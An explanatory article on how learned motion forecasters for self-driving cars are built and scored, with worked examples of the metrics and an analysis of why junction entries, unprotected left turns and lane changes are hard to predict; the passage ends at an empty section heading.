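# Evaluating learned motion prediction for self-driving cars at junctions and in interactive traffic

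## What does a motion forecaster do, and how is it scored?

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, is the task of estimating where the road users around a self-driving car will be over the next few seconds. Most current systems do this with a *forecaster*, a model trained on recordings of real traffic. The self-driving car is called the *ego vehicle*, and every other road user (car, truck, cyclist or pedestrian) is called an *agent*. The forecaster takes the agents' recent motion and a map of the lanes as input, and returns several possible future paths for each agent, with a probability for each path.

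The ego vehicle needs forecasts because crossing a junction takes time, and other vehicles keep moving while it crosses. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. If that car is 60 metres away when the ego vehicle begins a four-second left turn, and it keeps its speed, it will reach the junction just as the turn ends. The forecaster has to estimate whether the oncoming car will keep its speed, brake or turn off.

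### One forecast on its way through the car

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at the junction to make that turn. Yao (2026) describes the usual modular design in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of tracked agents. The forecaster extends each track into the future. The *planner*, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's path, then treats the forecast paths as constraints, in effect places to avoid at particular times.

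The forecaster's input consists of a map and, for each agent, a type and a sequence of positions, headings and velocities, recorded ten times per second in the largest public datasets. The map describes each lane segment as a chain of points and links it to the segments that lead into and out of it. It also includes crosswalks and sometimes the state of the traffic lights. The input doesn't include turn signals or where drivers are looking. From this input, the forecaster might assign the oncoming car a probability of 0.6 for driving straight on, 0.3 for turning into the side street and 0.1 for stopping. Each of these distinct futures is called a *mode*.

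Planners differ in how much of the forecast they use. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) distinguish two families. A single-trajectory planner keeps only the most probable mode of each agent and relies on frequent replanning to recover when the agent does something else. A contingency planner prepares several plans for different modes but gives them the same first moments, so that the car can wait to commit until the uncertainty resolves. In the left-turn case, a single-trajectory planner would treat the oncoming car as certain to drive straight on, while a contingency planner could have its own car roll forward a little and still be able to wait or turn.

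The cycle repeats with fresh tracks many times during one turn, so computing time matters. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) reports 67 milliseconds per scene for its own forecaster and 36 for QCNet, a widely used model from 2023, on one desktop graphics card.

This one-way chain is a simplification, because the ego vehicle also affects how others drive. If it edges into the junction, the oncoming driver may slow down. Yao notes that always forecasting before planning makes cars overly cautious, and that methods that do both jointly are attracting more research. The standard benchmarks still score forecasts that take no account of the ego vehicle's plan.

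### Why several futures, and how a network produces them

A single average forecast is useless at a fork in the road. Suppose half the drivers in a lane go straight on and are 30 metres ahead after three seconds, while the other half turn left and are then 15 metres ahead and 15 metres to the left. A network trained to minimise squared error and limited to one forecast will predict the mean, 22.5 metres ahead and 7.5 metres to the left. No driver goes to that point, which may well be on a traffic island. Similarly, if a driver will either wait at the line or cross, the average forecast shows the car stopping in the middle of the junction.

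Nearly all recent forecasters are transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies large language models. A transformer turns each item of input, such as an agent's state at one moment or a stretch of lane, into a vector called a token. It then updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others, by an operation called attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V$$

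Here the queries $Q$ come from the tokens being updated, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the tokens they can draw on, and $D$ is the dimension of each key. The better a query matches a key, the more weight the corresponding value gets.

*LANet* (Rahman, Choi and Min, 2025) has a typical design. Its encoder applies attention along each agent's own history, then between the agent and nearby map elements, then between the agent and its neighbours. It uses relative distances and angles, so the same layout gets much the same encoding whichever way the road points. The decoder makes one copy of the agent's encoding per mode and adds a different learned vector to each, which allows the copies to develop into different paths. After further rounds of attention, the network produces a rough path, a refined path and a probability for each copy. MoCAR instead generates a six-second path in four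 1.5-second pieces, updating the relevant lanes and neighbours after every piece.

Training is difficult because each recording contains only one future. The common remedy is a winner-takes-all rule, which computes the error of every mode but corrects only the one closest to the recording. This leaves the other modes free to cover different manoeuvres, but with little guidance. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the result as near-duplicate paths with confidence values that are hard to tell apart. This is one form of *mode collapse*, the failure to predict a future that is still physically possible. Zhou and colleagues instead generate the modes in order, each conditioned on those before it, and train the earliest mode that comes close enough to the recording rather than the closest one. In their tests, switching to this training rule lowered the share of cases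 with no mode near the recorded end point from 15.0 to 14.6 per cent and increased the average end-point error by 3.5 centimetres. Both changes are small, but they show that coverage can improve while precision gets worse.

### Marginal and joint forecasts

A *marginal* forecast gives each agent its own set of modes, independently of the other agents. In a *joint* forecast, each mode is a possible future for the whole scene, with one path for each agent and one probability for the combination.

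The difference between marginal and joint forecasts matters wherever two agents want the same space. If two cars arrive at a crossroads together and each goes first half of the time, a correct marginal forecast gives each car a 0.5 probability of going and 0.5 of waiting. Treating the two cars as independent gives a 0.25 probability that both go, although real drivers hardly ever do this. Mészáros (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving* that people continually adjust to one another, so marginal distributions can make a collision appear far more likely than it is.

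Joint forecasts take more computation than marginal ones. Six modes for each of eight agents combine into $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, possible scenes, most of them incoherent. Zhou and colleagues avoid enumerating these by having the network produce six whole scenes directly, with attention between the agents inside each scene and a single score per scene. According to Yao, marginal forecasting remains more popular because it takes less computation and is easier to evaluate.

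### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop* test compares a forecast with a recording, and nothing acts on the forecast. The benchmarks take a single moment from each scene, so they do not measure *temporal consistency*, which is how little the forecast jumps from one moment to the next. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulated car uses the forecasts to drive, and its movements affect what happens next.

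The closed-loop simulator nuPlan, which Bouzidi and colleagues used, starts each scenario from a real driving log. At every step, the planner proposes a path and a controller steers a simplified vehicle model along it. The other agents either replay their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, or follow a simple driver model that reacts to it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, comfort and time to collision. It is set to 0 if the ego vehicle is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. Bouzidi and colleagues found that forecasters with better open-loop scores did not always lead to better driving.

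### The formulas

Write $y_t$ for an agent's recorded position at step $t$, $\hat y_{k,t}$ for its position in mode $k$, and $T$ for the last step. The average and final displacement errors of one mode are

$$\mathrm{ADE}_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{k,t}-y_t\rVert ,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}_k=\lVert \hat y_{k,T}-y_T\rVert .$$

With $K$ modes, benchmarks keep only the best one and then average over agents:

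$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\mathrm{ADE}_k ,\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\mathrm{FDE}_k .$$

The usual choices are $K=1$ and $K=6$. As *PanguMotion* (2026) explains the distinction, $K=1$ tests the single most probable path and $K=6$ tests coverage.

The *miss rate* is the share of agents for which no mode ends inside a window around the recorded end point. For the Argoverse 2 dataset, the window is a circle with a radius of 2 metres. The rules in Waymo's *Motion Prediction* set separate limits along and across the direction of travel. These limits are half as large for agents that start slower than 1.4 metres per second, reach full size above 11 metres per second, and scale linearly in between.

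None of these scores depends on the probability of the winning mode. *Brier-minFDE* adds it:

$$\mathrm{Brier\text{-}minFDE}_K=\mathrm{minFDE}_K+(1-p)^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the mode with the closest end point. The penalty is 0 for full confidence in that mode and approaches 1 for almost none.

*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) takes in the whole distribution. If mode $k$ has probability $\pi_k$ and spreads a density $f_k$ around its path, then

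$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\log\sum_{k}\pi_k f_k(y) .$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better, and the measure heavily penalizes forecasts that are confident but wrong. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) train their model directly on NLL in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*. Bouzidi and colleagues report a variant, minNLL, that uses only the best mode.

The joint versions change the order of two operations. For $A$ agents, one first averages over the agents within a mode and only then takes the minimum:

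$$\mathrm{minSADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\mathrm{ADE}_{i,k} ,\qquad \mathrm{minSFDE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\mathrm{FDE}_{i,k} .$$

The S in minSADE and minSFDE stands for scene. A joint forecast avoids a miss only if a single mode places every agent inside its window. Joint Brier-minFDE uses the joint final error and the probability of the scene, and joint NLL multiplies the agents' densities within each mode before summing over modes. The names can be confusing because in Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, the joint quantities are named minADE and minFDE, without the S.

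### A worked example

Suppose two cars, A and B, approach a crossroads at right angles, each intending to go straight on. Their paths cross at the *conflict point*, 10 metres ahead of each car. In the recording, A drives through and B brakes to let A pass. The forecaster outputs two modes, one in which both cars drive on (probability 0.7) and one in which both hold back (0.3). The table shows the distance each car has covered and the resulting errors, all in metres.

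| | after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded | 5 | 10 | 15 | | |
| A, mode 1 (both go) | 6 | 11 | 16 | 1.0 | 1 |
| A, mode 2 (both wait) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.0 | 9 |
| B, recorded | 3 | 4 | 4 | | |
| B, mode 1 (both go) | 5 | 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 8 |
| B, mode 2 (both wait) | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The marginal scores use A's path from mode 1 and B's path from mode 2, so minADE is (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and minFDE is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. With a 2-metre window, neither path counts as a miss. The Brier penalty is $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$ for A and $(1-0.3)^2=0.49$ for B, so the average Brier-minFDE is 1.29.

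Joint scores must use both cars' trajectories from the same mode. Averaged over the two cars, mode 1 has an ADE of 3.0 and an FDE of 4.5, and mode 2 has an ADE of 2.75 and an FDE of 5.0. So minSADE is 2.75, from mode 2, and minSFDE is 4.5, from mode 1. The scene counts as a miss because neither mode puts both cars within 2 metres of their true positions.

To compute the NLL, we use only the end points and assume that each mode has a density of $\tfrac12 e^{-d}$ at distance $d$ along the lane from its predicted end point. The density at car A's true end point is then $0.7\cdot\tfrac12 e^{-1}+0.3\cdot\tfrac12 e^{-9}\approx 0.129$, which gives an NLL of 2.05. Car B's NLL is 2.89. The joint NLL is 10.60, more than twice their sum, because each mode is badly wrong about one of the cars.

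The forecaster could instead pair the same four paths so that either A goes and B waits (probability 0.7) or A waits and B goes (probability 0.3).

| | Marginal, original pairs | Joint, original pairs | Joint, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| minFDE | 1.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| Miss rate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brier-minFDE | 1.29 | 4.59 | 1.09 |
| NLL, both cars | 4.94 | 10.60 | 3.74 |

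In the original mode 1, both cars are within a metre of the conflict point after two seconds, which is a crash, whereas one car always gives way in the new pairs. The new pairing changes the joint distances but not the marginal minADE, minFDE or miss rate.

### Datasets and leaderboards

Four public datasets dominate the field. The figures below come mainly from Yao, from Waymo's rules and, for nuScenes, from *SHARP* (2026).

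| Dataset | Size | History | Horizon | Modes scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | about 576,000 scenes | 1 s | 8 s | up to 6, marginal or joint |
| Argoverse 2 | about 250,000 scenes | 5 s | 6 s | 1 and 6, marginal or joint |
| nuScenes | about 50,000 scenarios | 2 s | 6 s | 5 and 10, marginal |
| nuPlan | over 1,300 hours of driving | set by the user | set by the user | none: the score is for the drive |

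Errors from different rows are not comparable, because an eight-second forecast has more time to go wrong than a six-second one, and because Waymo averages its scores over 3, 5 and 8 seconds.

Argoverse 2 ranks entries by Brier-minFDE, while Waymo uses soft mean average precision (*soft mAP*). Waymo sorts the cases into eight groups by the shape of the recorded path, such as straight, left or U-turn, and ranks all predicted paths in each group by confidence. The most confident path inside an agent's window counts as correct, further hits are ignored, and paths outside the window count as errors. Each group's score is the area under the resulting precision–recall curve. The final score is the plain average over groups, so left turns count as much as straight driving, however rare they are in the data.

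Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. In the latest published comparison of marginal forecasts on Waymo's data, from July 2026, Knoche and colleagues reported a soft mAP of 0.502 for their model DONUT-NLL. The best earlier entry in their table scored 0.480, but the table leaves out methods with lidar input or extra training data. For joint forecasts of two interacting agents, the latest published comparison is a snapshot of the 2025 leaderboard that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026. Their own model, Parallel ModeSeq, is first at 0.298, ahead of IMPACT at 0.272. Its miss rate is 28 per cent for vehicles and 49 per cent for cyclists, where a miss means that none of its six predicted futures had both agents in roughly the right place.

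In October 2026, Xu and colleagues published a comparison of single models on Argoverse 2, excluding ensembles that pool several models. DONUT, the forerunner of DONUT-NLL, has the best Brier-minFDE at 1.79, followed by MoCAR at 1.83. On the multi-agent version of the benchmark, *IMR* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.06 over the previous best, QCNeXt.

Such scores can be close together, and they depend on what the developers optimised. Bouzidi and colleagues noted in 2025 that less than 15 centimetres of error separated the top hundred Argoverse 2 entries. When Knoche and colleagues selected six end points from DONUT-NLL's output for coverage, soft mAP was 0.502 and minFDE was 1.33 metres. When they selected for distance, with the same network weights, minFDE improved to 1.03 metres and soft mAP fell to 0.165.

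On Argoverse 2, subtracting DONUT's minFDE of 1.16 from its brier-minFDE leaves an average Brier penalty of about 0.63. A forecaster that gave all six modes an equal probability of one sixth would have a penalty of $(5/6)^2$, or 0.69, so the best models do only slightly better than that. This may be partly harmless, since several similar paths can share the probability of one manoeuvre. But a planner that keeps only the most probable mode is relying on the probabilities, which are the weaker part of the forecast.

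### Separate modules and end-to-end systems

Not every self-driving car has a separate forecaster that can be tested on its own. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) surveys the companies' public descriptions of their systems. According to the survey, Waymo keeps perception, prediction and planning as separate components that its engineers can test one at a time. Tesla uses an end-to-end network that works from camera images. Aurora, which automates trucks, detects agents and forecasts their paths in one joint step and adds rule-based constraints. Apollo, an open-source driving system, has included a separate prediction module since release 5.0. Abdel Madjid and colleagues concede that the algorithms in actual operation are difficult to determine, so their survey is weak evidence for how the 2026 fleets work.

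An "end-to-end" system is a single network trained from sensor input to planned path, and it may still forecast other agents' motion along the way. Yao observes that the competitive systems of this kind typically keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task. UniAD and VAD, two research systems that Zhou and colleagues cite, optimise prediction and planning together. All the formulas above still apply to such intermediate forecasts. If a network outputs only the ego vehicle's own path, any expectation about the other agents is implicit in its internal activations. Its developers then have no predicted path for those agents to compare with the recording, and have to judge the network by how the car drives.

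## Why are junction entries, unprotected turns and lane changes hard to predict?

The simplest forecast, the *constant-velocity baseline*, assumes that each agent keeps its present speed and heading. It is usually about right for a car in steady traffic on a straight road, but it fails in different ways for three manoeuvres. At a junction entry, the car could take any of several paths. In an unprotected turn, the driver turns across traffic that has priority and is not held back by a signal. The path is often obvious, but when the driver will go is not. In a lane change, the first sideways movement is no larger than a car's ordinary drift within its lane.

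### Junction entries

A car approaching a crossroads may go straight or turn, and its track looks the same either way until the driver slows down or steers. The map shows the forecaster which exits the lane allows, but not which one the driver wants to take.

Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026), in *PRISA*, compared simple extrapolation with learned models at three real junctions. Their system uses roadside lidar and is meant to detect near misses before they happen. Its forecaster predicts the next 2.4 seconds of movement from the previous 1.6 seconds, sampled at five positions per second. Two of the junctions are from the public R-LiViT dataset. The third is a crossroads with traffic lights in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where the researchers recorded 30 minutes of traffic. The table gives average and final displacement errors in metres.

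| Forecaster | R-LiViT, junction 2 | R-LiViT, junction 3 | Chattanooga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 2.43 / 4.66 | 2.24 / 4.17 | 1.80 / 3.63 |
| MID (learned) | 2.64 / 4.74 | 2.85 / 5.18 | 3.68 / 6.64 |
| Trajectron++ (learned) | 1.09 / 2.01 | 1.17 / 2.19 | 0.92 / 1.74 |
| FlowChain (learned) | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.93 |

The constant-velocity baseline beat one of the three learned models everywhere, although the best learned model's final error was lower than the baseline's by roughly three quarters or more. Bang and colleagues attribute the baseline's respectable scores to most junction traffic going straight. They say it does much worse on turns, which they describe as the main source of conflicts at junctions, but they do not report a separate error for turning vehicles.

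If a car turns left at a steady 5 m/s along a curve with a radius of 10 metres, it travels 12 metres in 2.4 seconds and ends up 9.3 metres ahead of its starting point and 6.4 metres to the left. A constant-velocity forecast puts it 12 metres straight ahead, an error of 6.9 metres, whereas the same forecast has no error for a car that drives straight on at that speed.

Learned models can have a milder form of the same fault. In ten minutes of traffic at Chattanooga, PRISA flagged 783 pairs of vehicles whose predicted paths crossed, with one vehicle entering the shared space less than 1.5 seconds after the other left it. Bang and colleagues attribute an unspecified part of this count to a bias towards straight motion. When a vehicle slowed down or began to turn, FlowChain at first predicted that it would carry straight on, into the path of cross traffic. The forecast became accurate only once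 the manoeuvre was under way.

A creeping car is harder still to predict, because its current speed is a poor guide to what it will do next. Suppose a car is rolling towards the line at 1 m/s. If the driver stops, the car will travel less than about a metre in the next three seconds. If the driver pulls away at 2 m/s², it will travel 12 metres and be in the middle of the junction. A constant-velocity model predicts 3 metres, which matches neither outcome.

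### Unprotected turns and the gaps drivers accept

A driver waiting to turn left watches a series of gaps between oncoming cars and eventually takes one. The lanes largely determine the path, so the forecaster mainly has to predict which gap the driver will take. Traffic engineers call this choice *gap acceptance* and measure gaps in seconds. The *critical gap* is the length that drivers are as likely to accept as to reject.

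A study published by the US National Academies used video from cars in four states to time the gaps that left-turning drivers accepted or rejected, 3,350 in all. The researchers modelled the choice with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{accept}\mid X)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1X+\beta_{\text{layout}})}}$$

Here $X$ is the length of the gap and $\beta_{\text{layout}}$ adjusts for the layout of the junction. The critical gap is the value of $X$ that makes the exponent zero and the probability one half. Around that value, a forecast based only on the gap's length is no better than chance.

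The accepted gaps varied widely. At junctions with traffic lights where the two opposing left-turn lanes lined up exactly, the 57 measured gaps that drivers of the camera-equipped cars accepted ranged from 2.7 to 15.7 seconds, with a median of 7.4. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study of 1,573 left turns in which the 15th, 50th and 80th percentiles of accepted gaps were 4.1, 6 and 8.6 seconds. The US *Highway Capacity Manual* uses a single critical value of 4.5 seconds for left turns across oncoming traffic, and has done so since 1985, according to its online supplement, HCM Volume 4. One value may be enough to estimate how many cars can turn in an hour, but it is of little help in predicting what a particular driver will do.

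Gap figures recorded on the road also reflect both the gaps drivers would accept and the gaps traffic happened to offer. Someone who took an eight-second gap might have taken a five-second one if it had come first. A driving simulator separates the two because the experimenter sets the gap.

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) had 16 drivers make 120 left turns each. Whenever a driver stopped at the line, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away, travelling at a constant speed that would bring it to the driver in 4, 5 or 6 seconds. The drivers went first in 47 per cent of the 1,878 turns analysed. They did so more often when the car would take longer to arrive, and also when it was further away. When the car was five seconds away, for example, they were more willing to turn in front of a fast car at 150 metres than a slower one at 90 metres.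 Some drivers decided mostly by distance, while others hardly took it into account.

Zgonnikov and colleagues explain the results with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which the driver accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough for a decision:

$$dx=\alpha\,(\mathrm{TTA}+\beta d-\theta)\,dt+dW$$

The variable $x$ is the running balance of evidence for going, $\mathrm{TTA}$ is the oncoming car's time to arrival and $d$ is its distance. The weight $\beta$ sets how much distance counts, $\theta$ is the point at which the evidence turns against going, $\alpha$ is the driver's sensitivity to the evidence, and $dW$ is random noise. The driver goes when $x$ reaches an upper boundary and stays when it reaches a lower one. Both boundaries close in as the car approaches:

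$$b=\pm\frac{b_0}{1+e^{-k(\mathrm{TTA}-\tau)}}$$

A driver facing a short gap therefore has to decide on little evidence. The fitted model reproduced the choices and response times of most participants, though it fit one of them poorly. If the model is broadly right, the same driver can face the same gap twice and decide differently, so even a forecaster that knew all of the driver's parameters could give only the probability of each choice.

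The time a driver takes to decide doesn't show whether they will go or wait either. *Are you sure?* (2024), later published as *How Sure is the Driver?*, tested 17 drivers in a similar simulator task and also estimated response times for decisions to wait. Drivers took longer to decide when the oncoming car was further away, in time or distance, but there was no evidence that decisions to go took longer or shorter on average than decisions to wait, so a car still standing at the line may be about to move.

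The exact probabilities from both experiments may not carry over to a city street. Nobody could get hurt in either one, and in the experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues, the drivers were 22 to 34 years old and the oncoming cars drove at 54 to 135 km/h. The effect of gap length is better supported, since it agrees with studies of real traffic.

Models that predict whether a driver will go or wait do fairly well. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that its gap-acceptance module was right in 83.6 per cent of test scenarios. In about one scenario in six, the driver went when the module predicted waiting, or the reverse.

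A driver's path is much easier to predict once their decision to accept or reject a gap is known. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) describes a framework that trains one copy of a trajectory model only on drivers who accepted the gap and another only on drivers who rejected it. The framework then draws paths from the two copies in proportion to the predicted probability of acceptance. This keeps going and waiting as separate predictions instead of blending them.

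### One left turn, second by second

Suppose now that the ego vehicle is the one waiting to turn left. An oncoming car is 50 metres from the conflict point and is travelling at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). At constant speed it arrives in 4 seconds. If its driver brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², the arrival time follows from

$$50=12.5\,t-\tfrac12(1.5)\,t^2 ,\qquad t=\frac{12.5-\sqrt{12.5^2-150}}{1.5}\approx 6.7\ \text{s}.$$

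The two futures separate slowly, because the difference in position grows with the square of time.

| Time | Distance left, constant speed | Distance left, braking | Difference | Speed when braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 50 m | 0 m | 12.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 37.5 m | 38.25 m | 0.75 m | 11 m/s |
| 2 s | 25 m | 28 m | 3 m | 9.5 m/s |
| 3 s | 12.5 m | 19.25 m | 6.75 m | 8 m/s |
| 4 s | 0 m | 12 m | 12 m | 6.5 m/s |

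If the ego vehicle needs 4 seconds to clear the conflict point, the oncoming car arrives just as the ego vehicle leaves if it holds its speed, and 2.7 seconds later if it brakes. Yet after one second, which is all the history the Waymo dataset supplies, the oncoming car's two possible positions are only 0.75 metres apart.

Speed is a better clue than position, since after one second the braking car has slowed from 12.5 to 11 m/s. But the driver may not keep braking. If the driver releases the brake and continues at 11 m/s, the car arrives after 4.5 seconds, only slightly later than if it had never slowed. Even with perfect measurements of the first second, the car could still arrive after either 4.5 or 6.7 seconds, depending on whether the driver keeps braking.

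The gap shrinks while the ego vehicle waits for more evidence. Even if the oncoming car keeps braking, the ego vehicle has to set off within 2.7 seconds to be clear in time, or within 1.7 seconds to keep a one-second margin. At 1.7 seconds, the two futures are still only about 2 metres apart.

A forecaster that has to predict this early should keep both futures, braking and constant speed, with probabilities that reflect how often drivers brake in such situations, and update those probabilities as evidence comes in. If it settles on braking too soon, the planner may pull out in front of a car that never slows down. If it always settles on constant speed, the ego vehicle misses usable gaps and may wait a long time. A single-trajectory planner depends on the forecaster ranking the two futures correctly within the first second or two.

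### Lane changes

In a lane change, the uncertain signal is sideways movement. Suppose a driver moves over by one lane, 3.66 metres, in a smooth curve that takes five seconds:

$$y(t)=\frac{3.66}{2}\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi t}{5}\right)$$

After half a second the car has moved 9 centimetres sideways, and after one second 35 centimetres. A car 1.8 metres wide has more than 90 centimetres of free space on each side in such a lane, so a driver wandering within the lane could easily produce the same movement. The centre of the car reaches the lane marking only after 2.5 seconds.

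*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, July 2026) presents DSiGAT, a model that predicts each vehicle's path and whether it will keep its lane, change left or change right. The model represents groups of up to six neighbouring vehicles as a graph, with links that carry the gaps and relative speeds between them, and uses 3 seconds of motion to predict the next 4. The data come from two US motorways in the NGSIM dataset, the I-80 and the US-101, and from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of highways.

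Overall accuracy was 90.1 per cent on the I-80 and 91.0 per cent on the US-101. On the I-80, assuming constant velocity gave errors of 1.23 metres after one second and 4.98 metres after four, compared with 0.19 and 1.34 metres for DSiGAT. The next table gives F1 scores for the I-80 as percentages. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted manoeuvres that happen) with recall (the share of real manoeuvres the model predicts).

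| Manoeuvre | 3 s before | 2 s before | 1 s before | Just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps lane | 93.7 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| Changes left | 89.3 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 95.6 |
| Changes right | 87.1 | 89.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |

The times in this table are measured back from the first frame in which the dataset assigns the car to its new lane, when the sideways movement is already well under way. In the five-second example above, a forecast made three seconds before that frame would come before any sideways movement. DSiGAT's early scores must therefore depend heavily on other clues, such as a slow car ahead and a free gap alongside. A version of DSiGAT that used only the vehicle's own motion reached an F1 of just 58 per cent for left changes and 54 per cent for right changes on the I-80.

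When DSiGAT misclassified a real lane change, it mostly predicted lane keeping and seldom a change in the opposite direction. In the failure cases that Asamoah and colleagues illustrate, the model instead predicted a lane change that never happened, after a car drifted slightly within its lane or responded briefly to a neighbouring vehicle. Both errors occur because a weak intention to change lanes and ordinary lane keeping produce nearly the same track. Random noise in the input makes the two harder to tell apart. Adding noise to the inputs, including 0.5 metres in position and 0.5 m/s in speed, reduced accuracy on the I-80 to 68 per cent and lowered the scores for lane changes more than those for lane keeping.

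DSiGAT computes a path for each of three manoeuvres and averages them, weighted by their probabilities. This causes the same averaging problem as at the fork in the road. If it gives 0.5 to staying in its lane and 0.5 to moving left, the predicted car ends up driving along the lane marking.

The test was also easier than real traffic. Asamoah and colleagues took their lane-keeping scenes only from stretches at least 5 seconds away from any lane change, and they removed vehicles that changed lane and changed back within 5 seconds. Both choices leave out hesitant drivers. Half of the I-80 scenes (7,734 of 15,466) centre on a car that changes lane, whereas most cars on a real road are keeping their lane at any given moment.

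That difference affects the share of alarms that are false. On the I-80, DSiGAT recognised 96.1 per cent of lane-keeping cars and 91.1 per cent of left changes. If 20 of 1,000 cars were about to change lane, a model with those rates would detect about 18 of them and raise about 38 false alarms for the other 980, so about two in three alarms would be false.

The published percentages also warrant some caution. Overall accuracy is an average of the recall for each manoeuvre, weighted by how common the manoeuvre is, so it can't be lower than the lowest recall. But in the main I-80 results, overall accuracy is 90.12 per cent and the lowest recall is 90.22 per cent. The US-101 results have the same problem. The discrepancy is small and doesn't change the pattern of errors.

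### Every driver is reacting to someone

All three manoeuvres have a conflict point, and what each driver does there depends on the other. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, treat a junction without signals as a game. Each driver tries to keep down a personal cost:

$$\text{cost}_i=\text{own progress and comfort}_i+w_i\times\text{closeness to others}_i$$

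The weight $w_i$ is large for cautious drivers and small for aggressive ones. The model estimates these weights from recorded driving. It then improves one driver's plan at a time while holding the others fixed. It repeats this until no driver can do better by changing only their own plan, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues criticise many earlier methods for treating other drivers' behaviour as fixed. This leaves out how real drivers creep forward, yield and adjust step by step to settle who goes first. Even knowing every driver's preferences may not be enough to predict the outcome. When two similar cars reach a crossroads together, "A goes first" and "B goes first" can both be equilibria, and a slight movement by either driver may determine which one occurs.

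The ego vehicle is also one of the drivers in this game. In *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that most forecasting models leave out its future motion. Only one of the seven earlier methods in their comparison included it. Their model makes a separate forecast for each path the ego vehicle might take, and it needs only a rough sketch of that path. In the left-turn example, the planner could get one forecast in which the ego vehicle edges forward and another in which it stays at the line.

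Such *conditional* forecasts carry their own risk, because recordings show what drivers did together, not what one would have done if the other had acted differently. Oncoming cars in the data often slow down around the time a turning car sets off. Sometimes they are reacting to the turning car, but sometimes the turning driver waited until they slowed. A model that treats every such slowdown as a reaction will predict that oncoming cars give way whenever the ego vehicle moves, which could lead a planner to turn when it isn't safe.

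### Broken rules and blocked views

Motion prediction models rely on the map, which describes lawful driving. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) sorts unusual trajectories into 31 categories by the origin of the problem, such as the driver's perception, the driver's decision or the surroundings, and by the data an observer needs to recognise it. Several of its examples take place at junctions.

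| What happens | Origin | Data needed besides the car's own track |
|---|---|---|
| Driver overlooks a sign and takes another's right of way | Perception | Other road users, surroundings |
| Driver knowingly takes another's right of way | Willingness to take risks | Other road users, surroundings |
| Car brakes too little while yielding and rolls far into the junction | Execution | Other road users, surroundings |
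| Someone takes a slow approach for giving way | Knowledge | Other road users, surroundings |
| Driver can't see the other vehicle and takes its right of way | Surroundings | Other road users, surroundings |

None of these can be recognised from one car's track alone. Rösch and colleagues likewise note that a car running a red light has the same track as one crossing on green, so only the state of the signal tells them apart. Creeping is also hard to interpret, because a driver who means to yield can still roll into the junction, and a driver who approaches slowly, as if to yield, may not intend to.

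Drivers also make forbidden manoeuvres in ordinary traffic. In 13 hours of video from a research junction in Braunschweig, Germany, Rösch and colleagues found several U-turns at a spot where a sign prohibits them. A forecaster that considers only the exits permitted by the map would not have included the paths those cars took among its predictions.

Blocked views add to the difficulty. In the National Academies study, a vehicle in the opposing left-turn lane hid oncoming traffic from the turning driver in 326 of 1,669 measured gaps, about 20 per cent. At junctions with traffic lights, the view was blocked in 45 per cent of gaps when the opposing turn lanes were offset by 6 to 10 feet in the unfavourable direction, but in only about 3 per cent when they lined up or were offset the other way. Drivers seem to allow for blocked views, since where the unfavourable offset was 16 feet or more, the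 view was blocked in 30 per cent of all gaps but in only 7 per cent of those that drivers accepted.

Occlusion makes prediction harder in two ways. The ego vehicle may clearly see an eight-second gap and expect a waiting driver to take it, while that driver stays put because a van blocks their view. Or the van may hide the oncoming car from the ego vehicle's own sensors, which leaves the forecaster with no track to extend for that car.

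### Few examples to learn from

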